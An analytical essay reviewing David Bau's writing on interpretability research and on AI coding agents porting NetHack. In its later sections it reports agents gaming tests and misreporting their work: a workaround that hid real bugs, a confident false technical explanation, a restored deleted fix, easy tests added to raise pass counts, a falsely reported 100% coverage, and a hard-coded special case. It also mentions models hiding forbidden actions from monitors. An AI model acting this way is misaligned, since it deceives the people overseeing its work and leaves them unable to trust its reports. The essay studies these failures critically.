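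- **Science** means using AI to investigate what thinking, belief and meaning are. Bau cites ROME here, along with work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues on how models represent meaning independently of any language.

Bau spends the rest of the essay defending science, although he has just ranked human understanding above it. This makes sense as a reply, because a demand for measurable results threatens science more than the other purposes. Human understanding is easier to reconcile with pragmatism. For example, Schut and colleagues could measure whether the grandmasters solved chess positions better after the lessons, which is the kind of test Nanda and colleagues ask for.

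### Galileo's telescope

Bau argues for science by telling the history of the telescope. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding their finest glass into spectacles, a valuable trade that Bau compares to pragmatic interpretability. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo heard of it in 1609, built his own and raised its magnification from three times to about twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate distant ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

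Bau compares AI to the Copernican revolution because it removes the human mind from the centre of our picture of thought, as Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe. For the first time, people have a second example of intelligence, and they can take it apart. He urges researchers to study what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use.

A reader named Davi objected two days later that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, since he had long been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added a passage about Copernicus, though the post still says that Galileo "was just curious."

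The correction moves Bau closer to his opponents. If Galileo was pursuing a question that observations could help to settle, he had something like a proxy task, though its larger goal was knowledge rather than safety. He also worked fast enough to meet a two-week deadline. He first saw Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610, and within about a week he had concluded that they were circling the planet. The telescope came from a practical trade, so the story supports paying for both kinds of work.

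We also can't conclude from one famous success that exploratory research is worthwhile on average, because few people remember the projects that found nothing. Suppose one exploratory project in 200 makes a discovery worth 500 units and the rest are worth nothing, while every practical project is worth 2 units. Exploratory projects are then worth more on average, at 2.5 units each. If only one in 300 makes such a discovery, they are worth less, at about 1.7 units each. But the chance that 200 exploratory projects produce no discovery is 37% in the first case and 51% in the second, so it would be hard to tell from a field's record which case it was in.

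In the better case, a laboratory that ran 20 exploratory projects would still have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A whole field can tolerate that risk more easily than one team with a deadline. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should do undirected work, so the two sides disagree mainly about how large that part should be.

There is some evidence that basic research has practical benefits. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts lists findings about networks' internals that led to better models. For instance, the discovery of "induction heads", the parts of a model that copy earlier text, helped researchers design new architectures. Like the telescope example, this list leaves out failures. Its examples also show AI becoming more capable rather than safer. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader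 argued that Newton and Darwin could never have planned their breakthroughs by predicting the effects. Another replied that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about.

The best evidence for Bau's view is in the pragmatists' own post. Nanda and colleagues report that the work on Sonnet 4.5 began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Members of the same team spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that might help models resist manipulation. Requiring a proxy task early on might have ended that project. Nanda and colleagues answer that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where discoveries are easier to make. Most university researchers don't have that access.

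If the aim is to make AGI safe, short timelines weaken the case for long-term science, since a discovery that takes ten years can't help with a system that arrives in three. They matter less to Bau's essay, because he values the knowledge for itself. But he also gave a more practical reason for understanding these systems in a September 2025 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *David Bau on How Artificial Intelligence Works*. He said engineers have always been responsible for understanding what they build, and called it a "fundamental error" to train computer scientists to accept neural networks as black boxes. Short timelines make that argument more urgent, though it supports studying the systems in use more than studying the nature of thought.

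### Does AI think?

Bau's comparison with Copernicus assumes that AI thinks, but in the essay he asserts this more than he argues for it. He gave some evidence in June 2026, in a second conversation with Mounk. He thinks language models work at several levels at once, using shallow patterns of words but also representing what the words mean.

Bau's simplest example is translating *gato* between Spanish and Portuguese, where it means "cat" in both languages. A model could copy the word. To see whether it does, researchers take the hidden state from a middle layer and apply the decoder that normally turns the last layer into a prediction. This produces English words such as "feline" or "cat", and sometimes the Chinese word for "cat". Bau concludes that the model translates by way of a concept that belongs to no language.

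But the decoder can only produce words, so the result could also mean that the model translates through English. Bau's example about copying is stronger. Models have one mechanism that copies text word for word and another that copies its meaning. If the context calls for copying an Italian passage into a Japanese page, the second mechanism produces Japanese.

In the DeepSeek audit, Bau had treated the model's working text as a view of its internal thoughts. He was more careful when he spoke to Mounk, telling him that this text is one more output and should be read with some skepticism. Suppose a model rejects a woman's loan application and its output includes a statement that her gender played no part. Developers train models not to express bias, so the denial is weak evidence. Researchers could test it by finding how the model represents her gender, changing only that, and checking whether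 the decision changes. Finding the representation would not be enough, because the model might not use it.

Bau also described an experiment by his student David Atkinson on whether models can report on their own internals. Atkinson trains a model on about a hundred ice-cream choices made by an invented person. Large models can then rate how much that person values chocolate or a bigger cone, although they were trained only on the choices. Early results suggest that a model can report what it has learned if training stores the knowledge in earlier layers, but not if the knowledge is stored too close to the output. Attempts to get models to report on individual neurons have largely failed.

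These findings count against the claim that language models only shuffle words. They do not disprove Aristotle, Aquinas and Descartes, although Bau's essay claims that AI does. Descartes was certain of his own thinking because he was aware of it. A model can represent cats or ice cream, but no one has shown that it is aware of anything. Bau is more convincing when he replaces the large question with smaller ones that researchers can answer by intervening in a model.

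### The dispute in 2026

A year after Nanda's post, the Anthropic team that had done so well by following its curiosity made a similar change. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had previously worked towards a full understanding of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

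Lindsey's reasons only partly match Nanda's. He emphasizes new needs for interpretability research more than its past failures. Anthropic needs to explain why its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of an earlier model.

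This supports Nanda's view that research should serve present safety needs. But it weakens his case for starting with methods that take little effort, such as reading a model's written reasoning, and strengthens Bau's warning that this text can differ from the model's internal reasoning. It may also make long-term science more neglected. Nanda and colleagues advised the next researcher to be practical because they thought most of the field was following its curiosity, which becomes less true as more teams switch to practical work.

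Some researchers still defend the goal of full understanding, and Leo Gao answered Nanda within days with an "ambitious vision" for the field. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious work might produce guarantees, such as assurance that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, and asks what pragmatic interpretability could offer to match them. Such a guarantee would be far more valuable than another monitoring tool, but the obstacles are serious. For example, when researchers disable one part of a network, the network can compensate, which makes that part look less important than it is. Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the programme is probably dead.

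A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects to how pragmatists judge research. It argues that if every project must beat simpler methods on a task, the field will lose work that explains models without outperforming those methods. This is a real risk for studies like Feucht's, which may reveal how a model represents meaning without improving anything.

The ambitious programme has also attracted commercial interest. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued at length that neural networks may be easier to understand than most people think, drawing both praise and scepticism. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (November 2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

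## December 2025 to late 2026: understanding code that AI wrote

In the same month that he defended curiosity-driven research, Bau tried giving up his understanding of a program to see what would happen. The program was a web page he had posted in 2009 that draws the Mandelbrot set, a shape that reveals new detail however far one zooms in. *Vibe Coding* (Bau, 2025) describes handing the page to Claude Code, an AI coding agent that writes, runs and revises code with little human help.

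"Vibe coding" loosely means building software with such an agent, and Bau distinguishes two kinds. Some programmers delegate small jobs and still understand the whole program, as his students seemed to do. Others let the agent build more than they have time to understand. Bau wanted to know what it means to "cede cognitive control to an AI", so he resolved to stop looking at all the code in detail.

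The last version without AI help had 780 lines. The agent expanded it to more than 13,600, and the result was much better. Ordinary JavaScript numbers hold about 15 digits, so at a zoom of $10^{15}$ the old program could no longer tell neighbouring points apart, and the picture broke up into blocks. A graphics chip is hundreds of times faster than the main processor but holds only about seven digits. The agent's code gets around this by calculating one reference point slowly and precisely, and then tracking only how far each nearby point differs from it. The Mandelbrot set comes from repeating the step $z \to z^2 + c$. If a nearby point differs from the reference by $\delta_n$ after $n$ steps, then

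$$\delta_{n+1} = 2z_n\delta_n + \delta_n^2 + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the difference between the two points' values of $c$. The graphics chip can store these small differences to seven digits, whereas they would vanish if it had to add them to a much larger number. The agent wrote nine versions of this method, and the page chooses among them according to the zoom level and the hardware.

Bau drew two rules from the experience. The first is to automate tests. Without them, the agent worked for about five minutes before it needed him to check the result, but with a good test it could correct itself and work for 30 minutes. The second is to test the tests, because the agent found solutions that passed without doing what he wanted. One way is to measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests run. Claude's first coverage tool falsely reported 100%. Bau told Claude to find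 the error, but it kept giving up when the work became difficult, on the grounds that coverage was already 100%.

Once the tools worked, they showed Bau which small part of the code was worth his attention. Although he was experimenting with not reading code, he also made one pass over it himself, because tests catch bugs but not bloat. He removed some passages that had been confusing the agent.

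Bau compared vibe coding to driving a truck, which can carry far more than a person on foot, but said he wouldn't want to live in a world where everyone went everywhere by truck. He feared that as AI makes the world more complex, people will make worse decisions and may even lose track of what they want.

Four readers commented within three days. Gabriel saw only a black screen on his PC, and Bau apologised and said he had been testing on a Mac. The fault was minor, but it shows a limit of both rules, since a coverage tool can't detect that nobody has tried a different kind of computer. Another reader, Groggy, called the approach "management by abdication" and asked what would happen if such code controlled a pacemaker or a power plant and people could only beg the model to fix it. Bau agreed these were good points, but said that railing against change was like staying in a beach house as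 a tsunami arrives. That doesn't answer Groggy, because a pacemaker manufacturer can use AI and still insist that somebody reads the code.

### A theory the agents invented

Bau next tried larger programs. A single agent ported the 1980 dungeon game Rogue to another programming language in 85 minutes. Porting its successor, Hack, took a few hours. He then spent four months trying to port NetHack, which programmers have been extending for decades, with a group of agents, but the attempt failed. He described the failure in May 2026, in the post that announced the Teleport Contest.

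NetHack uses random numbers for everything from fights to dungeon layout. Bau recorded games from the original C program and replayed the same keystrokes in the JavaScript port with the same random seed. Every screen and every request for a random number had to match, in order. Within two weeks the agents had a playable game and dozens of matching sessions. From mid-February to early March, about 18 sessions kept failing, although the agents were making a hundred changes a day.

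The cause was a difference in how C and JavaScript wait for the player to press a key. A C program can stop until that happens, but JavaScript in a browser has to return control to the browser and resume later, and every function involved must be written to wait. Some of the port's functions didn't wait properly, so the program ran ahead and used random numbers in the wrong order.

The agents had the C source and could see that the order was wrong, but they blamed the tests. They decided that the recordings divided the game at artificial points, and wrote code that held events back until the replay matched. When Bau asked about this code, an agent confidently gave him a technical explanation involving "sparse boundary frames", but he read the code and concluded that they didn't exist.

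Bau told the agents to delete the workaround. They did, saw many tests fail, and put it back. The failures came from real bugs that the workaround had hidden. With close guidance from Bau, the agents eventually fixed the waiting logic, and the number of failing sessions fell to three.

It stayed there for weeks. The false theory remained in comments, variable names and the structure of the main loop, and agents working on new bugs kept adopting it, even though their instructions prohibited it. They also began recording easy new tests, which raised the number of passes while the three hard sessions kept failing. Bau finally discarded more than 200,000 lines and started again. He considers this a terrible idea in most human projects, because old code holds thousands of hard-won decisions. But he could control exactly what the new agents read, so before restarting he spent days writing down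 what he had learned from the failed attempt. By May the second port was going better, though it still had problems.

The project had followed both of the December rules. A failing test shows that something is wrong, but the agents still had to work out why, and they could protect a bad explanation by changing the code around it. Bau discovered the false theory by reading a file, a practice he had tried to give up.

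### The contest

Bau opened the contest to find out whether others could do better. The task is to port NetHack 5.0, which the NetHack DevTeam (2026) released four days before the contest opened, with a warning that it might contain bugs. Contestants have to reproduce any bugs too, because they score only when their port draws exactly the same screen as the C program.

According to *The Teleport Coding Challenge*, the contest's website, the judges test each port on 88 recorded games and award one point for each matching screen, up to 22,670. Contestants can see 44 of the games, and the judges keep the other 44 secret to check whether a port works beyond the known cases. This phase was scheduled to close on 29 November 2026, with the top ten teams advancing to a second phase, in which they adapt their ports to a changed version of NetHack. The judges divide each team's score by a penalty that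 grows with the amount of code the team changes, so a port that is easy to maintain should do better. Final entries are due on 31 December.

After two contestants reported errors in the contest's tests, the organisers re-recorded 38 files and began requiring the cursor to be in the right place.

One of those contestants, known as serteal, had an almost perfect score by late May without asking an AI to rewrite the game. He used Emscripten, which converts C programs mechanically. The JavaScript it produced imitates the C program step by step, including its use of memory. People can play the game in a browser, but the code isn't readable. The organisers gave serteal an unofficial trophy and put such entries in a separate category from those written mostly by AI agents.

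The contest's organisers want to know whether agents can produce huge programs "that humans would actually want to own afterwards". An established tool can already make NetHack playable in a browser with less risk, so an AI port is worthwhile only if people can understand and change it. The first phase doesn't measure whether they can.

### The pony and the zombie

In July 2026, programmers were arguing over a port of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, and Andrew Kelley, who created the programming language Zig, disagreed over whether tests could catch the bugs in a million lines of unreviewed code. Bau thought the usual answer, that such code is fine if you test it well, made the problem sound too easy. In *Hunting Zombies*, he used two contest entries to show why.

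Florian Brand ran the first entry, xeophon, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Owen Lockwood built the second, lockwo. Both entries reproduce a short scene from one of the public games, in which a knight's saddled pony bites a kobold zombie. On the next screen, the zombie is gone, the pony has moved into its square, and there is a message that the zombie is destroyed.

Lockwood's port calculates the fight by rolling the damage, subtracting it from the zombie's hit points and checking whether any remain. If the zombie dies, the pony's maximum hit points rise by a random amount, and its current hit points may rise by a smaller amount. Here the maximum rose by one, so the smaller increase was zero, and the pony finished with seven hit points out of eight.

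Brand's port contains a special case for saddled ponies. When the bite lands, the program rolls the dice for damage and for growth but ignores both results. It then deletes the zombie and prints the message. It has to roll the dice because each roll uses up a random number, and skipping one would change everything that happened later.

The hit points are part of the hidden game state, the facts that the program tracks but doesn't show on this screen:

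| | Original C program | Lockwood's port | Brand's port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's hit points after the fight | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Zombie's hit points when it disappears | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The difference would matter in another game, because the bite does one or two points of damage with equal probability. If it did one point, this zombie would survive in the original, but Brand's code would destroy it anyway.

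Any reviewer who saw this code would reject it. But Brand's agent had produced about 130,000 surviving lines in five weeks, and a reviewer had no cue on the screen to look at the pony.

### Lockwood's comparison tool

Lockwood avoided the problem by giving his agent a stricter target. He altered the C program to record hidden state after every keystroke, including each monster's position, hit points and tameness, and had the port do the same. A third program compares the two records and stops at the first difference. It reports the keystroke, the monster, the two conflicting values and the nearby place in the C code, so the agent can find the function to fix. Brand's version of the fight would fail this comparison as soon as the zombie disappeared.

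Bau found another example in the held-out games, where Brand's port put a monster called a grid bug three squares from its proper place. The monster stayed in the dark for sixty keystrokes, so the mistake didn't show on screen. Lockwood's port had the monster in the right square throughout. An agent that saw only the screens would have had to trace the eventual mismatch back to an error made dozens of moves earlier.

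On 14 July, Brand led the category for AI-written ports and Lockwood was fourth. Brand's port was nearly perfect on the public games but did much worse on the secret ones. Lockwood's scored far lower overall, but with a smaller gap between its public and secret scores. Bau treats the smaller gap as a sign that the method works, but it doesn't show that Lockwood's port was better on unfamiliar games. For example, a port that scored 10,000 on the public games and 4,000 on the secret ones would have a larger gap than one that scored 3,500 and 3,000, but would still do better on the secret games.

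Two entries are also too few to isolate the tool's effect. Lockwood organised his agent's work around individual C functions, supplied the source code with each task, and blocked any change that made earlier results worse. Any of these could have discouraged special cases. A fairer trial would be to run the same agent on the same task with and without the comparison tool.

### Is unread code like a neural network?

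Bau concludes that code too large to read poses an interpretability problem. Anyone who knows JavaScript can follow a single line of Brand's port, just as anyone can follow a single multiplication in a neural network, but the port is too long to understand as a whole. He thinks people should therefore decide which hidden facts matter, build instruments to measure them, and review those instruments instead of all the code.

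The comparison understates how much easier code is to investigate than a language model. A programmer can search Brand's port for the word "pony", or write a short script to list every dice roll whose result the program ignores, but a neuron has no name to search for. Lockwood also had a reference program, which gave him the correct value of every fact he recorded. Nobody has such a list for a language model's activations, so researchers have to work out what an activation represents before they can say it is wrong. In this respect, his tool is closer to an unusually detailed test than to the causal tracing that Bau helped develop.

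The tool doesn't make a program understandable either. Serteal's mechanical translation follows the C program's own calculations, so it should pass nearly all of Lockwood's comparisons, although people would struggle to read it. Bau acknowledges that the tool checks only the facts Lockwood chose to record. He returned to this limit in his November essay on programs proved correct, *In Math We Trust*.

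Bau's own failed port is better evidence for the comparison. The code's comments and variable names were readable, but many expressed a false theory, and they misled every agent that read them. They were no more reliable than a language model's written account of its own reasoning, so Bau had to check them against what the program did, as he recommends for models.

### Testing without review

Some experienced engineers think that good testing can replace code review. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu reports seeing a workflow with heavy testing and no review produce much better software than any workflow that relied on review. Luu's preferred methods include fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs. A sceptic tried fuzzing with Claude at Luu's suggestion and quickly found several kinds of bug. Luu spent a decade at a company that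 tested this way and admits that the experience may have shaped this view.

The pony example doesn't refute Luu. Brand's agent could tailor its code to 44 fixed games, which is a weak test by Luu's standards. The contest supplies scripts for recording new games from the C program, so a contestant could generate thousands. Eventually a pony's bite would fail to kill a zombie, and the screens would differ. Recording hidden state would find the error sooner and show where it began. This is a practical advantage, but it makes Lockwood's method an improvement in testing, and Bau had recommended fuzzing in December. The Bun port could use the same approach, because the original program is available for comparison. New software usually has no such reference, so its tests are limited by someone's idea of what it should do.

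People can also skip code review when the result is easy to check. In May, Bau had found AI "oddly blind" to what was happening on NetHack's game board unless it had special tools. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September, on its third attempt, using tools it had built for itself. Kenny had expected to design the tools by hand, but didn't write or even read any of the code. A public game server recorded the win, so there was little doubt that the code worked.

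Most software has to meet several requirements, and an agent can meet the stated one while violating others. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in October about a game studio that gives its agents great freedom. When the studio asked GPT-6 Astra to fix the problems found in a security review, the model turned off the insecure features. Willison thought the studio's approach was working surprisingly well for a game, but had trouble imagining it for software where mistakes are more serious.

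Even code that works today may be hard to change. In February, Willison had warned that when the core of a program becomes a black box, its developers can no longer reason about it with confidence, which makes new features harder to plan. Luu's evidence about quality doesn't settle this. The second phase of Bau's contest addresses it more directly, because teams must update their code for a new version of NetHack with as few changes as possible. But serteal can run the new C code through the same converter, and the penalty will depend on how much the generated JavaScript changes. If serteal wins, the original C code may be the easiest version of NetHack to maintain.
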